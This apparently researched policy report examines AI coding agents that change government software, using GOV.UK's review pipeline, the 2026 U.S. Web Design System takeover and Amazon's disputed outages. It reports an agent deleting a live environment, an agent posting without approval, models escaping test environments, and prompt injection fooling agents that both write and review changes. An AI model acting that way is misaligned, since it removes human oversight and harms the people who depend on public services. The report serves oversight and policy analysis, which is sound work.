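# AI agents that change government software without human review: how failures go unnoticed and what public bodies should require

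## How a software change reaches a government system, and which steps an AI agent can take over

Governments use software to work out benefits and taxes, take applications and publish the rules that people act on. Civil servants and contractors change that software constantly. Until recently, a person wrote nearly every change and, in well-run teams, a colleague read it before it went live. AI agents can now do much of this work. An AI agent is a language model that is given tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person directing each one. If asked to correct a figure, it can find the file, edit it, run the tests and submit the result. If its permissions allow, it can also put the change live before anyone has looked at it. No public record documents an agent doing this to a live government system over a long period, but the products that make it possible are on the market, and public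 bodies have to decide how much of it to allow.

A change is any alteration to code, configuration, data structure or dependencies (the outside libraries a program relies on) that can affect a running system. Most changes are tiny. Whether a faulty change does harm depends largely on who or what checks it between the request and its release to production, the system that the public or staff use.

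### The path of one corrected number

In an invented example, a calculator on a government website tells people whether their household income is low enough for a benefit. The regulations set the threshold at £16,910 a year, but somebody typed £16,190, so the calculator tells a household with an income of £16,500 that it does not qualify. Fixing the error means changing one number in one file.

GOV.UK, the British government's website, is a good model for the repair because the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs it, publishes its working instructions. Its *smart-answers* application serves this kind of tool, a series of questions that leads to an outcome. *Updating smart answers and calculators* (2013) describes the team's routine at the time. A request reached content designers as a support ticket. They worked out what had to change, usually sent the responsible department a revised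 logic document to confirm that they had understood the policy, and passed the work to developers. The department then usually saw a preview. The ticket and the department's confirmation are the first records of the change, and the only ones that link the number to the law. Many such requests arrive together at the start of each tax year, when GOV.UK revises tax rates, thresholds, fees and benefit allowances. *Upgrading uprating* (2017) describes this exercise.

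A developer now edits the file. According to *Deploying changes for fact-check*, the rates sit in a configuration folder and the application looks up the rate that applies on the current date. A developer can simulate a later date in a preview, which is useful because a mistake in next April's threshold, deployed in February, has no visible effect until April.

The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, shown line by line and awaiting acceptance. It shows the old number, the new one, the author's name and the reason for the change. Opening it usually starts automated checks, which are tests, scans or rules that can block the change and that leave a log of passes and failures. For the threshold, a test might enter a household on £16,500 and check that the result is "eligible". A test can't detect an error in its own expected answer, so if the same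 author writes a wrong threshold and a test to match, the check passes.

The next step is human review, in which a person reads and judges the change before it takes effect. Approval is the separate, recorded decision that lets a change proceed, whether or not anyone has read it. GOV.UK keeps its code on GitHub, which, according to *The development pipeline*, blocks a pull request until the tests have passed and someone has approved it. Under *Merge a Pull Request*, two GDS people should review the change, one of whom is normally the author. A reviewer who understands only part of the change can record a partial review and ask a colleague to review the rest. The reviewer's name, comments and decision stay on file. The author or the reviewer then merges the change into the shared code, and GitHub attaches the pull request's number so that anyone can later trace a line of code back to the discussion.

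For most GOV.UK applications, nobody has to decide or do anything further to deploy a merged change, that is, to put it into production. According to *Deployments*, an automated workflow builds a packaged version, gives it a numbered tag and installs it in a test environment called Integration, where smoke tests quickly check the main functions. If the tests pass and the team has switched on automatic promotion, the version moves to a second test environment, Staging, and then to production, with smoke tests in each environment. A dashboard shows which version is running where. GOV.UK developers explain how this arrangement came about in *How and why we switched to continuous deployment on GOV.UK* (2021).

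In *Continuous delivery*, the Department for Education (DfE) also describes approving the delivery process instead of each individual change, although a colleague must still review every pull request. It says the whole process takes around ten minutes for one of its services. By contrast, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA)'s *Application deployment workflow* requires someone with the right permission to approve each production deployment.

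Monitoring begins once the number is live. GOV.UK's smoke-test suite, *smokey*, runs every few minutes to check that critical areas of the site work. A calculator with a wrong threshold still works in this sense, because it loads and returns an answer. Someone has to compare the figure with the law to find the error, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) arranges this for Housing Benefit. DWP's *Housing Benefit (Subsidy) Assurance Process for the financial year ending March 2025* contains a checklist of the year's rates. In the previous year's edition, DWP instructed whoever fills in the checklist to take the figures from the parameter screens of the local authority's benefit system, and the authority has to provide prints of those screens.

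### Handing the steps to an agent

A public body can give an agent more or less of this path. Three arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Step | People do the work | Agent proposes, person merges | Agent merges, person deploys | Agent does everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the change | Developer | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Read it before the merge | Author and a colleague | One or two people | Nobody, or another AI tool | Nobody, or another AI tool |
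| Merge | Author or reviewer | Person | Agent | Agent |
| Release to production | Person or automatic workflow | Person or automatic workflow | Person | Agent or automatic workflow |
| Watch the live system | Team and monitors | Team and monitors | Team and monitors | Agent and monitors |

By default, GitHub's Copilot coding agent proposes changes and a person must merge them. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository (a project's store of code) requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can review it, but someone else must approve it. This preserves the separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not approve it. GitHub's automated workflows also don't run on the agent's code by default until a person clicks to allow them, because the workflows may have access to secrets such as passwords.

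When an agent writes a change, there is no human author who understood it. A colleague can ask a developer who typed £16,910 where the figure came from. An agent may have copied last year's figure from an old circular, in which case the reviewer is the first person to think about the number. GOV.UK's rule of two reviews normally counts the author as one reviewer. An agent is not a member of GDS, so on a strict reading its pull requests need two human reviewers, while a developer's need only one besides the author.

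In some setups, an AI agent merges a change and a person deploys it. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes an optional setting that has the company's coding agent try to merge a pull request once all checks have passed. If the rules also require an approval, an AI tool can now give it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that a Copilot approval can count toward the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent. The September announcement mentions no exception for these pull requests, so an administrator could apparently let one company's product write, review and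 approve a change.

The safeguard at this step is for an independent person to read the changed line of code. The person who releases the software may see little more than a version number, a list of change titles and a row of passed checks. They can hold back a release on the morning of an election, but they would struggle to spot from this information that a threshold is wrong by £720.

This middle arrangement also depends on a separate release step. Where merging triggers deployment, as it does for many GOV.UK applications, an agent with permission to merge can also deploy. *Merge a Pull Request* accounts for this among human staff by limiting merging on some of those applications to people with access to production. A public body that grants an agent "merge rights only" on such a system has adopted full automation, perhaps unintentionally.

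**The agent does everything.** This removes the last human decision before the change reaches the public, so it is no longer certain that any member of staff knows about the change. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a smaller step in the same direction, a setting that lets administrators drop human approval before workflows run on the agent's code in exchange for faster feedback. Full automation still leaves the automated checks, any limits the body has placed on the agent's permissions, and every record from pull request to release tag. But if nobody reads those records, and the agent wrote both a threshold and its test, a wrong figure goes unnoticed until a claimant or caseworker spots it or staff work through an annual checklist.

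### Unreviewed, unapproved, unauthorised, unnoticed

Accounts of automated changes tend to conflate "unreviewed", "unapproved", "unauthorised" and "unnoticed", though each describes a different failing, and one can occur without the others. A change is unreviewed if no person has read it, and an unreviewed deployment puts such a change into production. A change is unapproved if no recorded decision let it proceed, and unauthorised if the person or system that made it lacked permission under the public body's own rules. A faulty change is unnoticed until a responsible person learns of the fault, and the detection time is the time from the change taking effect to that point.

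GOV.UK developers have documented a change that was approved without being read. They wanted to avoid handling routine updates from Dependabot, a GitHub service that opens a pull request whenever a newer version of a library appears. In a trial they describe in *Allow auto-merging of 'internal' Dependabot PRs*, a script approved and merged one of these pull requests using a personal access token, a credential that belongs to an individual. The approval record looked as though a developer had approved the update by hand. A person may also approve an update without reviewing it properly. In a survey of GOV.UK developers in early 2023, more than 90 per cent of respondents did not fully follow the guidance on reviewing such updates, and 58.3 per cent had not known it existed.

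By contrast, the service that grew out of the trial makes changes that are properly authorised but not reviewed. Each working day, *govuk-dependabot-merger* approves and merges updates without a person reading them, but only if the repository's team has opted in, the team has listed that kind of update, and the checks have passed. People therefore authorise a class of changes once, in advance. GOV.UK now tells its teams to use the tool whenever possible (*Manage dependencies with Dependabot*). Elsewhere in government, the Office of the Public Guardian, which supervises powers of attorney, recommends against automatic merging because nobody would be responsible for the result. Under the office's *Dependency auto-merge policy*, however, one of its teams automatically merges small updates wherever it considers the tests adequate.

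Approval is also separate from authority. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* confirms that owners and administrators can merge a pull request that has no approving review, so an unapproved change may be within the rules. The GOV.UK developers also worried that a developer without administrator rights could write a workflow that uses a bot's credentials to approve that developer's own pull request. The approval would then be recorded but unauthorised. None of the other three conditions determines whether anyone notices an error. People may well have written, read, approved and deployed the original £16,190.

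### What is particular to government software

A company that miscalculates prices loses customers, which signals that something is wrong. People claiming a state benefit have nowhere else to go, so an error in a benefits calculator may barely change how many of them use the service. Those it wrongly turns away are also unlikely to complain, because most of them will believe the result.

Errors also affect legal rights. The regulations determine who qualifies even when the software is wrong, so a household refused in error is still owed the money, and one paid in error may have to return it. Engineers can restore the old number in minutes, but people have to reopen each decision made in the meantime individually.

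Contractors do much of the work, so the agent may belong to a contractor and run under the contractor's settings. Amy Gleason, administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service and a senior official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), told an industry audience that government needs employees who understand what contractors are delivering, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Without such employees, a civil servant's approval of a contractor's change provides little scrutiny.

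GOV.UK recommends that tests exercise more than 95 per cent of an application's code before the application deploys automatically, but its developers acknowledge that nothing enforces this figure and that coverage can slip afterwards. Many benefit and tax systems predate this way of working and have few automated tests, so a change that passes all of them may still have had very little of its behaviour checked.

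### How far public bodies use AI to write code

The fullest official figures come from Britain, in the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025). For the trial, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025, the Government Digital Service (GDS) offered 2,500 licences to more than 50 public sector organisations and assigned about 1,900. Staff took up 1,100 for GitHub Copilot and 173 for Google's Gemini Code Assist. The main analysis is based on 424 survey responses from 31 departments, supplemented by usage data, mostly from Copilot, and eight interviews.

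Respondents estimated that they saved an average of 56 minutes per working day, 21 of them in reviewing code or analysis. The report describes no comparison group, and a month of usage data is missing. Government Digital Service itself warns of optimism bias and of double counting between tasks. The usage figures are more modest. Copilot users accepted 15.8 per cent of the lines it suggested, and only 39 per cent of respondents said they had committed any suggested code (saved it to a project's history).

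Those tools were assistants, which suggest code for a developer to accept or reject. Under the official guidance, developers should understand assisted code thoroughly and take responsibility for it as if they had written every line, according to *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The trial therefore does not measure how often agents write or merge government code. In the United States, Gleason said that staff at CMS and its parent health department have AI models in the browser for comparing and analysing documents but do not have agents at work. Her remark was about employees and does not establish what their contractors use.

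## The U.S. Web Design System in 2026: AI tools in code that many government sites share

The closest documented case to AI agents changing government software without review is the U.S. Web Design System (USWDS), a library of ready-made parts for government websites. In September 2026 a new team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other federal agencies, took over the system's public code repository and began using AI tools there. Many websites use the same code, so one faulty change could spread to many agencies, although USWDS doesn't calculate benefits or decide claims. Because the repository is public, outsiders could watch much of what happened.

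### How a change reaches the sites that use it

The design system's parts, called components, include buttons, date pickers and form fields. Each comes with the code that makes it work with a keyboard or a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud, mainly for blind users). Federal agencies put components into their own pages instead of building and testing each one themselves. State and local governments use them too, and anyone may copy the code.

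In *USWDS Monthly Call* (2021), the design system's team counted almost 400 websites using the system at 86 agencies, covering 27 per cent of executive-branch domains, with more than 250 million sessions a month. Newer estimates are larger but less precise. FedScoop's *Websites ‘in jeopardy’ amid U.S. Web Design System takeover, coalition tells GSA* quotes an open letter in which software developers and former government employees warned in September 2026 that one defect could put "thousands of systems at risk". That figure may well include more than federal websites.

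Each site runs its own copy of a numbered version of USWDS, and the site's developers, not GSA, decide when to update it. Login.gov, the federal sign-in service, has its own design system, built on USWDS. *Releases*, the version history of that system, records a jump from USWDS 3.4.1 to 3.6.1. It was published by 18F, a digital team inside GSA that the administration has since eliminated. Version 3.5.0, which came in between, had removed the styling that made a button look disabled when developers marked it with a certain label in the code. Developers now had to use a different marking, which screen readers also recognise.

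USWDS lists such changes in its release notes. Its *Release notes* (2023) for version 3.5.0 have one column for effects on accessibility and another for breaking changes, which require a site to alter its own code. But according to Login.gov's developers, USWDS hadn't documented this one as breaking. A team that updated without knowing about it could end up with buttons that no longer looked disabled. Login.gov's developers updated their own button styles to match in a later release and told their users to replace the old label. This happened well before the new team brought its AI tools into the repository, but a faulty change written by an AI agent would reach sites in the same way.

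Fixes also reach sites through updates, and some sites update very late. Drupal, a system for managing website content, offers a theme based on USWDS. The *U.S. Web Design System (USWDS) project page* shows 27 installations of an old release, 3.1.2, in the week of 15 November 2026, though some of these may not be government sites. A site that stays on an old version avoids new faults but also misses fixes, so a faulty component might remain on some sites for years even if the central team repairs it within a day.

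A service that GSA runs centrally has no such delay. Biometric Update's *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* reports that on 4 September 2026, Login.gov merged code that stores an identifier in a visitor's browser for 20 years. Five days later, Login.gov merged another change that attached the identifier to its analytics. Once Login.gov deploys a change like this, it affects people signing in to every agency that uses the service, without those agencies having to update anything. Biometric Update traced the changes through the public source code and doesn't suggest that AI wrote them.

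### How the project checked its changes

Federal agencies have a legal reason to care about the quality of the components, because Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires them to make their technology accessible to people with disabilities. The Section 508 requirements draw on an international standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. According to *USWDS Monthly Call* (2023), agency teams came to the USWDS site to find out how well each component met both, and the USWDS team was planning checklists with that information. GSA's *U.S. General Services Administration Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025) covers version 3.11.0. The accessibility and development teams had evaluated the components with manual testing and static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, and offered audit reports for 45 components.

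The project also had rules for code changes. USWDS tells first-time contributors that someone reviews every contribution before merging it, and it requires people who submit code to set up signatures that verify their commits. On its community page, it promises contributors a full design and code review. Under USWDS's *Release process*, the team could publish a new version only after the tests passed, at least one team member approved the pull request, and at least one reviewed the release notes.

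By the summer of 2026, USWDS was a team of one. These rules make little sense for a team that size, since the same person would have to write and approve each change.

### From twelve people to one

Matt Henry, the system's former engineering lead, describes its decline in *USWDS is dead. Long live USWDS*, a post on his blog, Mischief & Craft. In late February or early March 2025, GSA ended its contract with the company that supplied most of the staff. The team shrank from about 12 people to four civil servants. Within a month, only Henry and the design lead, who took over as product lead, remained. They abandoned their larger plans and mostly kept the system running. GSA later moved Henry to an unrelated project, and he left the agency in November 2025.

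In August 2025, a White House executive order created the National Design Studio to overhaul the government's websites and directed the head of GSA to work with the new design official on updating USWDS to match, according to FedScoop's *Federal CIO sees website redesign as key to digital services*. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, runs the studio. Government Executive (2026) reported that by February 2026 his team was working to reshape the government's main web design standards and to use AI to roll them out.

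Volunteers filled part of the gap at USWDS. In the spring of 2026 the project made it easier for outsiders to contribute, and Henry became its first maintainer from outside the federal government. A maintainer helps run a project's repository and usually has permission to handle other people's changes. Henry thought the project was becoming about as stable as it could be in the circumstances.

Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, then took up three leadership roles at GSA, including director of the division that houses USWDS. The New Republic's *DOGE Staffers—Including “Big Balls”—Are Back to Add AI to Government* describes him as a former official of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group. Anne Petersen, who led the system and was the last member of its old team, soon went on administrative leave. Henry dates this to August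 and attributes the decision to Corcos, while FedScoop's *A Trump team wants to automate U.S. Web Design System accessibility testing* (2026) dates it to the start of September. On 16 September, Robles (2026) reported in *GSA’s web design system head replaced with Treasury AI engineer* that the new head was Ryan Parker, who also came from the Treasury and describes himself as an AI engineer.

According to Henry, the new leadership removed all outside contributors and maintainers from the repository about two weeks after Petersen went on leave. People outside the team could still read the code and, in principle, comment on it, but FedScoop reported on 25 September that the new team had also blocked people from commenting and deleted posts. FedScoop relied on public GitHub activity, records it had seen, and GSA employees who spoke anonymously.

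### What the AI tools did

The project's repository had a file of instructions for AI coding agents, AGENTS.md, before the new team arrived. The file appears in a list of the repository's contents from late August on Ecosyste.ms, a service that catalogues open-source software. The list also includes CODEOWNERS, a file GitHub uses to ask named people to review changes to particular parts of the code. The list doesn't show whether the project required those people's approval, or how much anyone had used agents.

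According to Henry, the new activity began with a pull request to add automated reviews of other pull requests. Within about 24 hours, AI-generated posts filled the discussion board, and old issues and pull requests were closed in bulk with standard AI-written explanations. Many new pull requests also appeared, some with breaking changes. Henry writes that a bot submitted two dozen overnight. Reading that many carefully, at 20 minutes each, would take a full working day, and Parker appeared to be the only person on the team.

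Henry describes one of the new pull requests, which began with a one-sentence idea he had left on the project's issue list the year before. An AI tool turned the idea into an architectural decision record, a document that sets out a team's technical choice and the reasons for it. Henry feared that an agent would build what the record described once someone or something approved it. The pull request closed after a couple of hours, and the proposal went no further. He attributes the closure to the bots, but a person could have closed it.

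There is good evidence that AI tools wrote proposals, but it is less clear how independently they worked. Parker may have asked for each pull request, or he may have left an agent running overnight. The repository would look much the same to an outsider either way.

For the later steps the evidence gets thinner:

- **Review.** The pull request for automated reviews indicates that the team wanted AI tools to comment on changes. No published account establishes whether such a review could count toward a required approval at USWDS, as Copilot's now can, or whether a person also read the changes.
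- **Approval and merging.** One contributor urged the team to hold off "before merging anymore AI vibecoded work", FedScoop reported. (Vibe coding means relying on AI tools so heavily that the developer may not understand the result.) The wording implies that the team had already merged some AI-written changes. That is one contributor's impression of who or what wrote the code, and it doesn't identify who approved or merged it.
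- **Release.** Pipeline Mag's *USWDS Wants AI to Test Accessibility. Agencies Inherit the Gap* (2026) states that no version had shipped under the new process by 30 September. The magazine labels the article AI-generated, and no other account confirms the point.

There is also no public report, from September or since, of a faulty AI-written change reaching a USWDS release or a live government site, so there is no detection time to measure. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the changes were sound, because nobody would report a fault they hadn't noticed.

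Henry titled part of his post "Humans are not in the loop". The public evidence makes that a reasonable suspicion about the decision record, but it is unproven for merged code. There is also no sign that the changes were unauthorised in the sense used earlier. Corcos had put Parker in charge of the system, and running the repository was presumably part of the job.

### The plan to automate accessibility testing

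In the week of 21 September, Parker wrote in a GitHub post titled "our priorities" that he wanted to "automate as much accessibility testing as possible across current and future USWDS versions". In other posts he wrote that the aim was to build on the system's work and maintain "the standards that make USWDS valuable", FedScoop reported.

This approach has some merit. USWDS already used automated tests, which were easy to repeat after every change. The repository had 342 open issues in late August and almost nobody to deal with them. Henry concedes that USWDS had always moved slowly enough to be fairly criticised for it. "As much as possible" also leaves room for people to do the rest of the testing, though in the posts FedScoop quotes, Parker doesn't make clear whether anyone will.

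The dispute is therefore about how much accessibility testing a machine can do. Henry estimates that only about 30 per cent of the work can be reliably automated. He told FedScoop that most of the rest is evaluating how a real person would find using the site, particularly someone who uses a screen reader or other assistive technology. He considers that part impossible to automate by definition, because it concerns human experience.

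An automated scan can check that an image has a text description or that a form field has a label. A scan has more difficulty determining whether the description suits the image, or whether a blind user who types a date in the wrong format hears the error message in time to correct it. The disabled buttons in version 3.5.0 are a simpler example. A scan is unlikely to flag a button that looks ordinary, and a person has to know that the button should be unavailable to see the mistake.

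Sheri Byrne-Haber, who founded the accessibility programme at the software company VMware, told FedScoop that AI working alone detects only about half of violations because it doesn't understand how people use assistive technology. Her figure is compatible with Henry's because he was estimating a share of the testing work and she was estimating a share of the faults. The easiest tests to automate might catch some of the most common faults, so a team that dropped all manual testing wouldn't necessarily miss 70 per cent of the problems.

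Both figures are practitioners' estimates, not measurements of current AI models. The share may well be rising, because a language model can attempt checks that an older scanner can't, such as judging whether a description matches a picture. Finding out would take a trial in which AI tools and experienced testers examine the same components and disabled users check the results. The new team hasn't published such a trial. Until it does, an agency has no good basis for treating an automated pass as equivalent to the combined testing that GSA reported in 2025.

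Henry also complains that the AI tools pass the work on to users. He quotes a request, from a discussion about explaining terms to readers, for the community to share examples and findings before anyone chose a design. The advice is sensible, and the comment lists the right things to establish, including whether the feature would work with a keyboard and a screen reader. Henry objects because the USWDS team used to take responsibility for finding these things out. A small agency team that has lost staff of its own cannot take over that work.

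The coalition behind the open letter asked GSA for seven things, including access for the community maintainers, the return of former leaders and staff, and "rigorous manual accessibility testing and documented quality assurance". Its members argued that agencies had trusted that USWDS would run, that somebody had tested it for accessibility, and that people who understood the consequences had reviewed the updates. FedScoop asked GSA for comment when it published the story on 29 September, but the article includes no reply.

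### What was left once the outsiders had gone

Much of what is known about this episode comes from people who had no official duty to watch the repository. Henry had not been assigned to read the machine-written decision record and came across it by chance. If he had been away that week, nobody would have noticed that a check was missing.

The outside maintainers were a stronger safeguard than casual readers because they knew the code and had formal access to the repository. But GSA could withdraw that access at any time, and it did so at about the time the number of proposed changes rose sharply. No published account describes a formal control that replaced them, such as a named person outside the new team who must approve each change. GSA may have introduced one internally, and federal rules on change control may also require one, which a later section considers. As far as the public can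 tell, though, the written promise that someone reviews every contribution now depends on a single official and whatever tools he chooses.

That leaves the agencies that adopt new versions, which are supposed to do some testing anyway. USWDS recommends that each site test its own pages with users, since the central team can't predict every way a site will use a component. But many agencies don't test much. FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The audit cites a GSA survey in which 60 agencies reported testing only about 37 per cent of their public-facing websites for accessibility in the past year. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, which had lost accessibility staff in 2025, told the auditors it had no data on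 how accessible its deployed technology was.

Complaints from the public are not a dependable substitute. The auditors posed as members of the public and reported accessibility problems to 23 agencies between September 2025 and February 2026. By May, nine of the agencies still hadn't fixed the problems reported to them. If a fault were in a shared component, an agency would also have to recognise that it came from USWDS and report it there. Otherwise, every other site with the same component would keep the problem.

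On 1 October, Robles (2026) reported in *Technologists to create ‘trustworthy’ copy of GSA web design system* that some of the critics plan to create an independent version outside GSA. GitHub users had already made more than a thousand copies of the code by August, but maintaining a copy is harder than making one, because someone has to test components and fix security flaws for as long as sites depend on it. Each agency would also have to decide for itself whether to switch. Sites that stay with the official version would keep getting updates from a repository that the former maintainers can no longer review.

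## The case for a person approving every change

The strictest response to what happened at USWDS is to require that a person other than the author read and approve every change before it goes live, whether a person or an agent wrote it. GOV.UK already comes close, with an exception for routine library updates. Supporters can argue that a public body must be able to name who decided, and that an agent can repeat its own mistake in the tests it writes. A second reader who knows different things will catch some of those mistakes, and waiting for that reader does less harm than the mistakes would.

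### Somebody has to answer for the decision

When a council refuses someone a benefit, the claimant can ask who decided and why. If a faulty calculator led to the refusal, the answer includes whoever released that version. An agent can't be answerable in this way, because agents "do not genuinely bear responsibility", according to an article from United Nations University, and no committee can call one to give evidence. The Office of the Public Guardian had a similar worry when it advised against merging library updates automatically.

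Even with their name on the approval record, an approver hasn't really decided anything if they can't refuse a change or have five minutes to read thirty of them. According to a commentary in FedScoop, debates about oversight focus on whether a human reviewer exists and neglect the authority that person has.

The need for a responsible person also doesn't mean that someone must read every change. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, argues for tying every action an AI takes to a human principal, the person it acts for. A manager could meet that demand by switching on an agent and accepting responsibility for whatever it does. But if the agent set a wrong threshold, this manager could only take the blame and couldn't explain the threshold to the claimant, because they had never seen it. The need for an explanation is a good reason to review changes that affect someone's rights, but a weaker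 reason to review a reworded internal error message.

### The same mistake twice

Suppose new regulations raise the income threshold for a benefit, but only for claims made after 1 July. An agent overlooks the date and applies the new threshold to everyone. It then writes a test in which a household that claimed in June gets the new threshold, and the test passes. More tests from the same agent might well pass too. A benefits officer who has spent the spring answering questions about the 1 July date would probably see the problem at once, perhaps without being able to read the code.

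People who review changes all day also miss faults. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argues that they soon stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. A later section covers the evidence on this. Requiring approval is still worthwhile if reviewers catch enough faults to justify the time and money it takes.

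In an invented example, a review costs £20 in staff time, one change in a hundred is faulty and reviewers catch half the faults, so the public body spends £4,000 for each fault caught. A threshold error that cost 50 households £20 a week would do that much damage in four weeks, before counting the work of reopening their claims, but a spelling mistake on a help page never would. Supporters of reviewing every change can reply that nobody knows which changes are harmless until someone has looked, since £16,190 and £16,910 differ only by two swapped digits. This reply is less convincing where the risky figures are kept in their own folder, as GOV.UK's rates are.

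### Why the second party has to be different

Separation of duties is much older than software. In a finance office, the clerk who adds a supplier to the books shouldn't also approve that supplier's invoices, because they could then invent a company and pay it. Dual authorisation, a related control, requires two people to agree to the same action, as when a large cheque needs two signatures. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a colleague may notice if a clerk types an extra zero.

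Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of the small city of Dixon, Illinois, stole more than $50 million from it over about two decades while running its finances with little oversight. In 2011, a colleague covering for her during a long absence asked the bank for the city's statements and found an account she didn't recognise. The colleague could find the fraud without special expertise because she had access to the statements and was not involved in the scheme.

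Software teams use review and approval both to stop a dishonest developer from inserting harmful code and to have an honest developer's work checked. If one agent writes a change and another approves it, the approval may provide neither protection, even though the record lists two parties.

A human colleague has a job to lose and may report dishonesty, whereas an agent has no such stake. Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. CyberScoop describes this as a lingering problem with language models. If the agent that writes a change and the agent that reviews it run on the same model and read the same document, a hidden instruction that fools the first could also fool the second.

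Honest errors raise a similar problem, because two copies of one model learned from the same data and are likely to miss some of the same errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A reviewer who catches half leaves ten. But if 12 of the 20 come from a misreading that both copies share, the second copy passes all 12 and catches perhaps half of the other eight, which leaves 16. Someone would have to measure the real overlap, which could be larger or smaller. A second agent still has some value, especially if it works from the regulations without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A model from another company might share fewer of the errors, but it would be no more accountable.

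### What the 2026 advice asks for

In Route Fifty's *The great AI escape(s)*, Alan Shark, who teaches public policy at George Mason University, advises cities and counties that a person should approve anything involving money, benefits eligibility, public records or physical infrastructure "before the action executes, not after". He wrote this in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

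In May, six national cybersecurity agencies published joint guidance on AI agents. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* calls it the first of its kind from several governments. CyberScoop reported that the guidance recommends human sign-off for high-impact actions and leaves system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

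Neither would require a person to approve every change, since both would apparently let an agent correct a typo unsupervised. But Shark's list is broad in practice, because much of what benefit and tax software does involves money or eligibility. The case for having a person approve the remaining changes depends on doubting that public bodies can reliably tell a consequential change from a trivial one.

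### Amazon's disputed outages

In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Two months later, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without human intervention, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. Gizmodo reported that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

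Amazon publicly blamed "user error". It said someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions attached to an account, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. Amazon also rejected the newspaper's claim that AI tools had been involved in a second AWS outage. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

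After the December outage, Amazon required peer review for access to production. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't said who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the main failure was the agent's judgement, a person should have to approve any step as drastic as deleting a live environment. That person also needs to see what the steps will lead to. Tech Policy Press, writing about this outage, warns that a log could contain 47 approvals of individual operations and no information about the outcome.

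If permissions were the main failure, Amazon already had a suitable approval rule and needed to stop an engineer's account from bypassing it. AWS similarly advises its customers to set limits outside the agent that apply to everything it does. A public body needs both remedies. It also can't rely on individual staff to keep approvals switched on. According to Information Age, an Anthropic study found that around 20 per cent of new users of its coding agent let it approve all its own actions, and that the share rose to over 40 per cent with time.

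The reported requirement for senior sign-off came from a separate set of incidents in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including an outage of nearly six hours. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that a briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a recent trend of incidents. In the note, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Citing the same newspaper, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting.

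Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon denied any such requirement existed. In its own statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. The sign-off rule is a poor precedent for a public body to cite because its existence is disputed. NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report about internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers working on 335 critical systems had to get two reviews before deploying a change. Both that report and Amazon's denial could be true if the reset applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not AI had helped.

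If the sign-off rule did exist, it would suggest that Amazon thought the approver's experience mattered. The one AI-related incident that Amazon acknowledges shows why it might matter. An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, so a person already stood between the AI and the live system. Much the same happened at Meta, where an agent posted a wrong answer on an internal forum without waiting for approval, and an employee who acted on it exposed user and company data to unauthorised colleagues. Information Age reported that nearly two hours passed before anyone discovered it. At both companies, the person who acted relied on the AI for the facts. A second engineer would have helped only by checking those facts elsewhere or, in Amazon's case, by knowing that the wiki was out of date.

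### When a fix can't wait

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in a benefits site on a Saturday night and an agent has written a patch. Few people would want to leave the site exposed until a reviewer arrives on Monday. A workable exception is to let one person on call read and authorise the patch, then have a second person review it straight afterwards, perhaps by the next working day at the latest. If the second person rejects the patch, the team replaces it or rolls it back. This is consistent with Shark's advice, because a person still decides before the change takes effect. Sometimes the team can instead roll back to an earlier version that somebody has already reviewed.

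An emergency is also a bad time to leave an agent unsupervised. Kiro was reportedly trying to fix a problem when it deleted the environment. AWS describes a workflow that pauses the agent, sends the decision to a reviewer's mailbox or an approval app, and continues once the reviewer answers. With a reviewer on call, approval could take minutes. A public body would still have to pay for the on-call rota. It would also have to count how often staff use the emergency route, because a team under pressure will be tempted to call ordinary work urgent.

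### When there is nobody to ask

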